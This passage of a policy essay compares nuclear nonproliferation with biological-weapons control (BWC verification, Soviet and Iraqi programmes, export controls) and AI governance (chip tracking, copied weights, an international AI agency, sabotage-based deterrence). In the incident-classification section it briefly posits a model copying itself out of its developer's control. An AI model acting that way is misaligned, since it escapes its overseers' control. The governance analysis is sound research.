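More basically, people disagree about whether a given experiment counts as a defence or a danger. Supporters of gain-of-function research hope that it will show which natural viruses to watch for and design vaccines against. In *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, the American Society for Microbiology objects that the new categories are so broad that they will hamper the country's ability to deal with outbreaks.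 Its chief strategy officer would rather invest in safe facilities and training than prohibit the work.

The government replies that the possible benefits of some experiments clearly do not outweigh the risks, and that the policy does not ban the development of essential medical products.

A hypothetical example shows why the two sides struggle to settle the question with numbers. Suppose a programme has a one in 10,000 chance each year of accidentally starting a pandemic that kills ten million people. Its expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. If natural pandemics kill an average of 500,000 people a year, the programme would offset that toll by reducing those deaths by only 0.2%. Researchers cannot directly measure a benefit that small, and they have too little experience to confirm a risk of one in 10,000.

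The calculation also leaves out misuse. Better containment reduces the chance of an accident, but it can't prevent misuse once instructions for making a more dangerous virus are public. The risk of misuse is Esvelt's main reason for opposing work that identifies pandemic viruses. It is a stronger argument against publishing a new method than against repeating a well-known experiment. The case for enhancing a virus is strongest when the work answers a question that scientists can't answer with weakened strains or natural samples, and when health agencies would act on the result. Labeling research "defensive" doesn't show that it meets either condition.

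The funding ban and the DNA policy place few limits on private research. Officials plan to consider wider rules, but for now a company can pay for an experiment that the government would refuse to fund.

### Mirror life

Proposed limits on mirror life concern an organism that nobody has made. Many molecules can exist in a left-handed and a right-handed form, and living things consistently use one form in their proteins and one in their DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems recognise molecules partly by their shape, so they might not detect it, and the viruses that kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it.

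In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. Some of them had previously worked towards making one. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to support attempts to do so. They thought success was at least a decade away. They did not want to stop all work on mirror molecules, which can be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

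One objection to the warning is that a mirror bacterium might starve, since much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. The scientists replied that some nutrients have no handedness and that engineers could help the bacterium use others. People also disagree about how early a ban should begin, because a mirror version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins could help chemists produce drugs but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

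A ban on creating mirror bacteria is easier to justify than a ban on enhancing viruses, because few people claim to need a complete mirror bacterium and no laboratory would have to give one up. Prevention also matters more than usual, because existing vaccines and immunity might offer little protection. A list of known pathogens would not include a mirror bacterium, so rules based on the possible results of research have a better chance of covering it.

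### The WHO pandemic agreement

Most controls on DNA and research are national. The main new international agreement on pandemics, which World Health Organization (WHO) members adopted in May 2025, is mostly about preparing for outbreaks and sharing what countries need to fight them. It covers disease surveillance, health systems, research, local production of medicines, and fairer access to vaccines and treatments.

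The agreement was not yet in force when Berman wrote in April 2026. Countries left the hardest part of the negotiation to an annex, which is meant to ensure that countries that share samples of a new pathogen also receive some of the resulting vaccines and medicines. The agreement can take effect only after countries adopt the annex and 60 of them ratify the full agreement.

Negotiators deliberately avoided distinguishing between natural and man-made pandemics, so the agreement is an all-origins measure. Its provisions on hospitals or vaccines would be just as useful after an attack, but very little of it would help to prevent one. The closest it comes is a provision for countries to strengthen their management of laboratory risks, including through training in biosafety and biosecurity. Berman reasonably argues that the general duty to prevent pandemics should also cover the misuse of synthetic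 DNA. But the agreement doesn't mention DNA screening, so a government that preferred not to require it could interpret that duty differently.

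## What happened when nuclear controls were applied to biology?

The WHO agreement leaves the prevention of deliberate attacks mostly to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972. Since then, governments have tried most nuclear nonproliferation measures in biology. The table lists four of them.

| Nuclear measure | Biological counterpart | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty with inspections | BWC | A ban since 1975, but no inspections |
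| Material accounting | Inventories of dangerous pathogens | Some help against theft, little evidence of what a state is doing |
| Export control | Common control lists of the Australia Group | In use, though many importing countries object |
| Securing stocks and employing weapons scientists | The same programmes, extended to former Soviet biologists | Real successes, until relations with Russia broke down |

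### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) took effect in 1975 and had 189 members by 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). Members may not develop, make or keep biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. A vaccine company can therefore keep anthrax bacteria legally, and an inspector who found anthrax would still have to work out why it was there.

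The BWC has no inspectors, however. The Soviet Union opposed on-site inspection, and Western governments thought biological weapons had too little military value to justify a long dispute about it. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Since 1987, members have also promised to send annual reports on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks. Nobody checks these reports, and for many years most members didn't send one.

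### What the Soviet Union hid

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the BWC and then enlarged its own weapons programme. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and one plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, had ten 20,000-litre fermenters.

In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. It took until 1994 for the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues to show that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility on the same day.

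Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director who defected in 1989, told Western governments how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was. British and American experts visited four of its sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that made little sense for civil medicine, although their hosts denied any wrongdoing. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Russia then agreed to further visits, but it never opened its main military laboratories, and the visits stopped within a few years.

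A huge programme stayed mostly hidden for more than 15 years in a closed country that admitted no inspectors. Its secrecy is only weak evidence that inspections would have failed. The experts who visited in 1991 quickly became suspicious, though Pasechnik had told them where to look.

### What inspectors found in Iraq

Iraq is a better test, because inspectors there had more power than any ordinary treaty would give them. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council set up a special commission to find and destroy Iraq's forbidden weapons. Its inspectors visited Al Hakam, the main biological weapons plant, that year, but could not disprove Iraq's claim that it was a civilian factory.

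Inspectors made their breakthrough using trade records, which showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria, in the late 1980s. Iraq said its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so it had bought nearly two centuries' supply of a product that keeps for a few years. Inspectors could not trace about 17 tonnes. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin. It admitted filling bombs and missile warheads only in August, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. The commission had Al Hakam demolished in 1996.

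Inspectors uncovered Iraq's biological weapons programme in 1995 by pursuing material that was unaccounted for. Iraq said it had destroyed the weapons in 1991, but it had not kept adequate records, so inspectors could never reconcile the figures. American and British officials cited the gaps as grounds for suspicion before the 2003 invasion, and the gaps helped to persuade governments, wrongly, that Iraq still had a weapons programme. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no stocks and no direct evidence of plans for a new biological programme after 1996.

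### From an expert study to a rejected protocol

While these discoveries were under way, BWC members asked government experts whether verification was technically possible. The experts met in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 measures, including satellite images, declarations and on-site inspections. They concluded that no single measure would be enough but that combinations could be useful.

Participants at the BWC Special Conference (1994) generally agreed that this study was a good basis for further work. They also noted that experts still had to decide which agents, types and quantities would matter. The IAEA has set such a quantity for plutonium, 8 kg. Nobody has found a convincing equivalent for anthrax, let alone for a virus that spreads by itself.

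Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995, but governments had settled little two years later. In a text from the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), square brackets mark disputed wording around the deadline for a state's first declaration, the organisation that would receive it, and even the word "verification". By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a complete draft. Under it, members would have declared their most relevant facilities, accepted some visits to them, and allowed investigations of suspected violations.

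The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that it would not catch cheats and would put American biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk. In December, the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the members suspended their review conference for a year.

The American criticism was partly right, because a government could have left a secret site off its declaration and most visits would have gone to declared sites. But the draft also provided for investigations at other sites, and an imperfect system might still have been better than none. Several developing countries also wanted the protocol to loosen export controls, which Western governments refused, so the talks could have failed even without the American decision.

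### The working group of 2023–2026

The subject came up again in 2021, when the United States proposed a working group on measures that could, among other things, "enhance assurance of compliance". CBW Events, a service that reports on the treaty's meetings, noted that governments were still divided over new verification talks when the 2022 review conference opened. The conference set up a group to cover seven topics, including verification, and required the group to decide by consensus.

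The BWC Working Group will probably produce a modest result. On verification, its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) mainly recommends another working group. The new group would consider mandatory declarations, on-site measures, investigations and ways to protect confidential information, and report to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032. The draft would also give the BWC a permanent staff of seven.

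American policy seemed to change in September 2025, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would lead an effort to enforce the BWC through an AI verification system. Fluegel (2025) calls the announcement unexpected, and The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* notes that it followed more than two decades of American opposition. AI might help analysts compare a state's declarations with its imports and scientific papers, but governments would still have to agree on what to declare and whom to let in. By August 2026, American delegates were raising questions about the phrase "legally-binding" in the passage on verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

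CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) describes how the group failed to adopt a final report in December 2025. The group continued into 2026, and by the end of August delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the text, with five working days left, all in December. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) also reports a warning from Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, that the whole process could implode.

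The 93.5% figure overstates how close the group was to success. Agreement on each paragraph lapses if governments reject the whole, and the open issues included some of the hardest, such as trade restrictions. Most delegations broadly supported the draft, but Iran and Russia had objected in recent sessions, and either could block it under the consensus rule. The technical question from 1994 was also still open. In a UN transcript, a facilitator proposes that the next group discuss prohibited activities, agents and toxins, "including quantities", and equipment. If governments adopt the report, they will have agreed only to more talks about inspections.

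### Can anyone verify a biological ban?

Sceptics of biological verification argue that even willing governments could not make it work. Their argument rests on four premises.

One problem with applying nuclear-style inspections to biology is that a weapons facility can be very small. Around 2000, in a project called Bacchus, the US Defense Department tested this by building a small plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment and using it to produce harmless bacteria similar to anthrax. Inspectors have little chance of finding every facility that small in a large country.

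The best reply is that a military programme needs much more than a room. It has to test the agent, fill munitions and train people to use them, and the Soviet and Iraqi programmes both had large factories. This reply is strong for anthrax, which doesn't pass easily from person to person, so an attacker needs a lot of it. The reply is much weaker for a contagious virus, which the first victims would spread. The premise is therefore strongest for the weapons most likely to cause a global catastrophe.

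Sceptics also point out that the same equipment has legitimate uses. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a weapon, and staff can clean it before inspectors arrive. But inspectors can still ask whether the whole site fits its stated purpose. Al Hakam was supposed to make animal feed, but it was in the desert and its buildings were spread far apart, as if to survive bombing. Such oddities justify more questions but rarely prove anything.

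Inspections can also expose commercial secrets, since a company's most valuable asset may be a strain of microbe that an inspector could carry away on a swab. Inspectors can reduce this risk by testing samples on site, looking only for listed pathogens, and leaving the samples behind. Companies can cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. These precautions also make cheating easier, so governments would need practice inspections to find a tolerable balance. The 2025 draft encourages such trials with industry.

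The remaining premise, that organisms multiply, is the most damaging to nuclear-style accounting.

### Counting something that grows

Each time a bacterium divides, one cell becomes two. After 20 doublings, one has become

2^20 = 1,048,576

or about a million. A milligram of bacteria could therefore become about a kilogram. If the population doubled every 30 minutes, this would take ten hours, given enough nutrient and a large enough vessel.

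Suppose a laboratory declares ten vials of a dangerous bacterium. A worker removes a speck from one vial, grows it elsewhere and lets the original culture recover overnight. Inspectors will find ten full vials, and the material unaccounted for will be zero. To match nuclear safeguards, they would have to notice the loss of a milligram within hours, whereas nuclear inspectors look for the loss of kilograms within a month. People can also collect many pathogens from nature and build some from published sequences, as a team in New York did with poliovirus in 2002.

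Laboratories still keep inventories, which help managers find out who had access to a pathogen and whether a vial is missing, but even this is difficult. In 2014, staff clearing a storeroom near Washington found six forgotten vials labelled as smallpox, two of which contained live virus. All known stocks had supposedly gone to two secure laboratories decades earlier.

Accounting makes more sense for things that don't multiply. Growth medium was the clue to Iraq's biological weapons programme. Inspectors can also count large fermenters and filling machines, and DNA suppliers can keep records of orders. However, these items have many innocent buyers, so a discrepancy is a reason to investigate but weaker evidence of a weapons programme than missing plutonium.

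### Raising the cost of cheating

Even if these replies are right, biological inspections would still not be as reliable as nuclear ones. Supporters of verification argue that inspections can still deter a government by making a secret programme slower, more expensive and more likely to be discovered.

Suppose inspections have an independent 10% chance each year of exposing a secret programme. A ten-year programme would then have about a 65% chance of being exposed, compared with 19% for a two-year programme. Inspections of this quality could discourage a big state programme like the Soviet one, but they would be much less effective against a short project by a few skilled people.

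Weak inspections also do harm, because inspectors will wrongly suspect some honest facilities. A government that passes an inspection may cite the result as proof of innocence. Intelligence agencies would presumably keep looking, so the greater danger may be a series of accusations that nobody can settle.

### The chemical comparison

Chemistry is dual-use too. A chemical plant can make pesticides or ingredients for nerve agents, much as a fermenter can serve two purposes. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has routine inspections. Rhodes and Kemp note that diplomats originally dealt with chemical and biological weapons together, and that both conventions prohibit non-peaceful uses.

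The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals according to how dangerous and how commercially useful they are. Companies declare production above set quantities, and inspectors visit more than 200 industrial sites in a normal year. Inspectors also watched governments destroy about 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, finishing in 2023. The Soviet and American governments each had large stocks and wanted the other's destroyed. No government now admits to having biological weapons, so inspectors for a biological treaty would have no declared stocks to check.

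Chemical inspections have limits as well. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up a declared stockpile, but international investigators later blamed its government for a 2017 sarin attack. No member has requested a "challenge inspection", the convention's procedure for searching a suspected site at short notice.

Dual use alone does not explain why the BWC lacks inspections, since chemicals are also dual-use and are inspected. Chemicals do not multiply, and a large attack requires tonnes of them, so measuring quantities reveals more than it does for pathogens. The politics also differed, as the American chemical industry helped design its inspections, while the American pharmaceutical industry opposed routine visits under the BWC protocol.

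### Export controls and the Australia Group

Export control transferred to biology more easily, because officials can block the export of a fermenter without knowing what every laboratory is doing. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement, began in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. In the early 1990s it added pathogens and biological equipment to its common control lists. Its members, now 42 countries and the European Union, each decide on their own exports but consult the others before approving a sale that one of them has recently refused.

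In the 1980s Iraq legally bought anthrax strains from an American culture collection, which would be much harder today. Export licensing made its biological weapons programme harder to expand but did not end it. In 1988 Iraq ordered three 5,000-litre fermenters from a European company but couldn't get them because the seller had no export licence. It then moved smaller fermenters from a veterinary vaccine plant to Al Hakam.

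New technology may weaken export controls, since a genetic sequence can cross a border as a computer file. One of Kemp and colleagues' 80 questions is how trade rules could respond better to synthetic biology. Russia and China also remain outside the Australia Group.

The main complaint, made by importing countries, is that the controls break the BWC's promise of peaceful exchange. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes the issue as still deeply contested after the August session. Many countries make a similar complaint about nuclear suppliers, but those suppliers can make a sale conditional on the buyer accepting IAEA inspections. Exporters of biological equipment have no such inspections to require, so they have fewer ways to reassure themselves short of refusing the sale.

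### Helping weapons scientists

In 1991 the United States began paying to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, at first mainly nuclear ones. It later extended this "cooperative threat reduction" to biology. American money helped Kazakhstan dismantle the Stepnogorsk plant, and in 2002 a team neutralised anthrax that the Soviet military had buried on an island in the Aral Sea.

From 1994, an international centre in Moscow also paid former weapons scientists of all kinds to do civil research. There is some evidence that such grants helped. In 2005 Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber published a survey of 602 Russian scientists, about a fifth of whom said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Those with Western grants were less likely to say so. However, the survey measured only stated willingness, and governments may have given grants to scientists who were already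 better disposed to the West.

Employing scientists works in much the same way in both domains, because physicists and biologists both need salaries, but securing stocks works differently. In 1994 the United States flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, and the uranium could not be regrown. Removing a collection of anthrax strains leaves the bacteria in the soil and deprives doctors of samples they use for diagnosis, so programmes concentrated collections in fewer, better-protected laboratories.

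Those laboratories later became a source of conflict. Russia left the Moscow centre's agreement in 2015, and in 2022 it accused the United States of running weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories that had received American help. The Security Council rejected Russia's request for an investigation. In the working group, Russia has kept pressing for declarations about military laboratories abroad. An inspectorate that both sides trusted might have tested the accusation at the start.

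### How much does politics explain?

All four categories of nuclear controls transferred to biology, since each describes something governments have tried or proposed there. Among the measures themselves, payments to scientists and export controls worked to some extent, but pathogen accounting can't do what plutonium accounting does. Nobody knows whether the Biological Weapons Convention would work with inspections, because governments have never added them.

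The failure to agree on verification for the Biological Weapons Convention was mostly political. The experts who studied verification in 1993 thought combinations of measures could help, inspectors visit dual-use chemical plants every year, and governments had a complete draft protocol in 2001. If the United States had supported the protocol, the convention's members might well have had declarations and some visits by now.

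But inspection is also a worse political bargain in biology than in nuclear control. A government that admits inspectors risks exposing its secrets in return for information about its rivals, and in biology it would learn less about them. Even well-meaning governments therefore have a reason to hesitate before letting inspectors in.

Biological weapons have also spread less than many people feared. CBW Events credits the BWC with a major part in this, even though the treaty has no inspections. The treaty may have helped by making the weapons shameful, although many armed forces also doubted the value of a weapon that acts slowly and might infect their own troops. Neither restraint would do much to deter a small group that wanted to start a pandemic, and routine inspections of declared facilities would probably miss such a group.

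## Which nuclear and biological categories carry over to AI?

Nuclear policy had mixed success as a model for biology, but it still seems to be the most common source of ideas for controlling catastrophic risks from AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history, strategy or law to recommend policies for AI.

### What researchers take from nuclear history

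Hatz searched three academic databases and the web for works in English, and then followed up their references. She kept works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain. She left out those that mentioned the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory, and those that recommended nothing. The remaining works deal with four problems:

- How governments first handled a new and transformative technology, mainly in the 1940s.
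- How rival states can avoid a dangerous race or war.
- Which international bodies and agreements could set limits and check them.
- How a national regulator can keep a hazardous industry safe.

Many of these works also list reasons to doubt the comparison. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI has uses throughout the economy. It is largely software, which is hard to detect, and private companies lead its development. It also changes quickly, and people disagree about how dangerous it is.

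Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite these differences, because nuclear history can supply concepts, warnings and a wider range of options, though not a template. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the wartime atomic bomb project that AI developers cannot rely on secrecy to keep a long lead over their rivals. He therefore argues that they should not leave safety work until just before they build a powerful system. This lesson carries over because it depends on spying and competition, which AI developers also face.

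The lesson of the Baruch Plan is more ambiguous. The United States proposed in 1946 that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Some researchers conclude that rivals won't accept a plan that preserves one country's lead, while others stress that great powers were at least willing to discuss such a radical idea. Both readings are reasonable, so the plan is a poor guide to how ambitious an AI treaty should be.

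Hatz is right that an analogy can help without providing a template, but her review can't establish how much it helps. She selected works that draw lessons, so she was bound to find some. A researcher who learned nothing from the comparison would probably not have published it. A warning is also valuable only if someone would otherwise have made the mistake, and a precedent for discussing a bold proposal is not evidence that the proposal would work.

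Transferring a measure, and not just a concept, requires knowing why the original measure worked. The table lists four possible reasons.

| Original measure | AI version | What the original relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for nuclear material | Tracking advanced chips | Scarce material that inspectors can measure and nobody can copy |
| IAEA | An international AI agency | Governments that admit inspectors, and time to improve the rules |
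| Nuclear deterrence | Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project | Weapons that survive an attack, and attacks that are easy to recognise |
| Biosafety levels | Developers' safety levels | Familiar organisms, tested precautions and some outside checks |

### Counting chips like uranium

Developers train an advanced AI model by running huge amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips, which gradually adjust the model's numerical values, or "weights". Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments can control this computing power more easily than data or algorithms. They give four reasons:

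- Large data centres are detectable because they need so many chips and so much electricity.
- A supplier can refuse to deliver a chip, whereas data and algorithms are easy to share.
- People can count chips and calculate how much work they can do.
- A few companies dominate the supply chain, and some steps depend on a single company.

On the last point, chips may be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of six to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good on the control lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls.

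Sastry and colleagues compare two difficult stages in the production of each technology. Miners and mills turn ore into uranium concentrate, which an enrichment plant makes suitable for a reactor or a bomb. Factories turn raw materials into chips, which a developer uses to train a model that may or may not be dangerous. The researchers admit that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing. This matters for inspection because a centrifuge can be reused, so inspectors need to know what it has been used for as well as where it is.

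A simple calculation shows how counting chips could help. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which is the nearest thing AI has to the IAEA's significant quantity. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Reaching the threshold would take

10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds

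or about 29 days. Inspectors who knew how many chips a company had could therefore work out the largest model it could train in a given time. If they also had sales records and serial numbers, they could compare the chips that factories had made with those in declared data centres, and investigate any that were missing.

Inspectors would find it hard to tell what AI chips were doing, because the same data centre can train a model that breaks the rules or answer harmless questions from customers. Monitoring the work would reveal this, but Sastry and colleagues think present methods would probably be too intrusive for use between countries. Drug companies raised a similar objection to inspectors taking samples of their microbes. Chips also give off no radiation, so border guards can't find them with the detectors they use for nuclear material.

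The computing needed for a given AI capability also shrinks over time, because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. The plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't change, though analysts disagree about the minimum. If the computing requirement halved every year, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 310 in five years and about 10 in ten years. Some specialised models with dangerous abilities may need little computing even now. Sastry and colleagues therefore suggest that chip controls may affect when people gain a capability and who gets it first, but not whether it spreads. This is "delay" in the sense that Kevin Esvelt uses for biology, and its value depends on whether anyone builds defences in the meantime.

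### Why copied weights break the comparison

A trained model's weights are a file. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. If someone steals 8 kg of plutonium, the owner's stock falls by 8 kg, and an inspector can look for the shortfall. Copying a model's weights leaves the original file intact, so an inspector would find nothing missing.

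Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to releasing model weights. Bomb designs are also information, but a design alone has often not been enough to make a bomb, because the builder still needed the material. Someone who obtains a model's weights can skip the most expensive stage and use the finished model.

Material accounting suits AI chips, which resemble nuclear equipment, but it fails for the models that people train on them. Those models spread more like bacteria. A worker can grow a new culture from a speck and leave the declared vials full, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Someone can likewise copy a model and leave the original in place.

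Controls on chips still have some effect after a model is stolen, because the thief needs chips to run it. Running one copy takes far less computing than training, but running thousands at once may still require a data centre. Chip controls would therefore limit a criminal who wanted many AI agents to attack computer networks, but would hardly limit someone who needed one copy to explain how to make a pathogen.

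Sastry and colleagues find the nuclear record encouraging because there has been no nuclear terrorism in nearly 80 years. They give inspection and export controls some of the credit, which seems fair. However, those controls protect material that a terrorist can't copy, so their success is weak evidence of how well governments could protect model weights, which can be copied.

### An IAEA for AI

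In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested an international agency like the IAEA for superintelligent AI, and Hatz found that researchers often discuss this model. They hope such an agency could set standards, carry out inspections, promote safe use, do technical research and help countries cooperate. But most of them doubt that anyone could simply copy the IAEA, which has had trouble enforcing its own rules.

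Whether the objection about software holds depends on what the agency would inspect. An agency that counted chips might be able to verify a limit on very large training runs. Mauricio Baker, whose study Hatz reviewed, argues that verification problems could be manageable if inspectors focused on hardware and governments developed the methods early. But the same agency couldn't verify a ban on possessing a particular model, because it would have to search for copies of a file.

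Slow rule changes are a more general problem. The IAEA began work in 1957, but governments didn't agree on the model protocol for finding undeclared nuclear activities until 1997. An AI agency that took forty years to correct a weakness would be inspecting obsolete systems. Member governments could let the agency's technical staff revise the thresholds without a new treaty each time, but they may be reluctant to give an international body that much discretion over a valuable industry.

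The large role of private companies in AI is less of an obstacle to inspection than critics suggest. IAEA inspectors already visit privately owned plants, because a government that accepts safeguards obliges the owners to cooperate. A government could impose the same obligation on AI companies. Expertise is a harder problem, because the companies that build advanced models hold much of the knowledge needed to inspect them.

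Some critics also point out that people still disagree about the dangers of AI, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima showed everyone what nuclear weapons could do. But the Baruch Plan failed the following year, so agreement about the danger isn't enough. In Hatz's account, the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux and his colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. If they are right, an AI treaty with inspections depends less on persuading everybody that AI is dangerous than on whether the American and Chinese governments both expect to gain from restraint. The failure of the biological protocol supports this view, because governments that had renounced biological weapons still refused inspections.

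Incident classification is a less ambitious function that may transfer more easily. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that the IAEA gives countries standard terms for classifying nuclear incidents, so that officials don't have to argue about meanings during an emergency. This doesn't rely on scarce material or access to a rival's secrets. AI incidents are harder to classify. For example, governments might disagree about how serious it is if a model copies itself out of its developer's control but does nothing harmful. They could still agree that the developer should report it.

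Many of the researchers Hatz reviews want to combine functions from several existing bodies instead of copying one. That makes sense, because an agency can share a vocabulary even with countries that would never admit its inspectors.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. If only one state had such a system, it might be able to dominate all the others, so its rivals would have a strong motive to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could begin with cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, bomb data centres. If every government expected such sabotage, none would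 try to race ahead.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear threat of retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that MAIM instead disrupts a project before it becomes dangerous. It therefore doesn't require weapons that can survive a first strike, and sabotage may deter even if nobody can prove who did it. But MAIM works only if rivals can see how far a project has advanced, the project remains vulnerable, and its owner would rather stop than fight.

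Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are vulnerable now because data centres are hard to hide underground, security at most developers is lax and the chip supply chain is fragile. But Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the basic threat is not credible, because neither country could hit much without using nuclear weapons. Projects may also become less vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers protected their projects well against cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

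AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) questions whether rivals could see enough of each other's AI progress for deterrence to work. A spy may count the chips in a data centre but miss a better algorithm. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis also worries that AI systems designing their own successors might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this at months to years. Nobody has observed such a process from start to finish, so a government that relied on the slower estimate would be taking a large risk.

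Another dispute concerns the "red line" that would trigger sabotage. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line and MAIM doesn't, because a country either has or hasn't launched its missiles, while AI improves gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest fully autonomous AI research as the line, and add that vague threats can work too. For example, the United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

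The example is weaker than it looks, because a country can avoid that American threat by not attacking. AI developers are already doing the work that is supposed to become unacceptable, and their government would have to stop them at some point. Strategists usually think making a rival stop something is harder than deterring it from starting. A vague line also tempts a government to take one more small step.

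Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise what may be the most damaging objection. A state that gives up its project loses the project, and a state that suffers sabotage loses much the same thing, so it might as well try. Suppose success is worth V, sabotage stops the project with probability s, and trying costs C more than stopping. Trying pays if

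(1 − s) × V > C

Suppose a state values a successful AI project at 100 and sabotage works 90% of the time. Its expected gain from trying is 10, so the threat of sabotage deters it only if it expects to lose more than 10 by trying. In nuclear deterrence the loss is enormous because it includes the destruction of the attacker's own cities. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), it might be little more than the price of some data centres.

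Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state would also have to pay to protect its project and that its rivals could escalate step by step. They add that MAIM would be useful even if it only slowed a determined state. These replies raise C, but partly through the threat of a wider conflict, which is what worries the critics.

They also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. The argument is partly fair, because governments would have reasons to sabotage a threatening project even if no one had named the strategy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. But treating attacks on data centres as normal could make governments readier to order them. MAIM would therefore reduce the danger only if its proposals for talks, inspections and gradual escalation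 eased tensions more than its threats raised them.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts numbers on the argument for the case in which the United States leads. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The product is

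0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252

or about 25%. These are personal judgements, and small changes matter. Lowering each number by ten percentage points gives 15%, while raising each by ten gives 39%. Delaney adds that even if such a balance emerged, its stability would depend on verification, because each side would fear that the other was continuing in secret.

Deterrence also conflicts with protecting weights. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM have a reason to avoid the strictest cybersecurity, so that rivals can watch a project and disrupt it if necessary, whereas people who want to keep weights away from terrorists have a reason to tighten it. A nuclear state can guard its plutonium better without making its rivals' missiles less effective, but an AI developer may not be able to keep criminals out while letting foreign intelligence services in. Governments could perhaps protect the files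 and leave the buildings exposed, much as the 1972 missile treaty kept cities exposed, but spies who can't get into the files will also learn less about progress.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes relying on resilience instead. Under this strategy, the United States would make its AI infrastructure harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. This would help even if threats failed to deter anyone. But infrastructure that is harder to disrupt is also harder to sabotage, so following this advice would weaken a condition of MAIM.

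### Safety levels borrowed from biology

Laboratories use four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that rarely make healthy people ill, and level 4 is for the most dangerous pathogens, such as Ebola, which staff handle in sealed cabinets or while wearing full-body suits with their own air supply. In the United States, a federal manual recommends a level for many organisms, and each institution assesses its own experiments. Laboratories that hold certain listed pathogens, including some of the most dangerous, must also register with the government and accept inspections.

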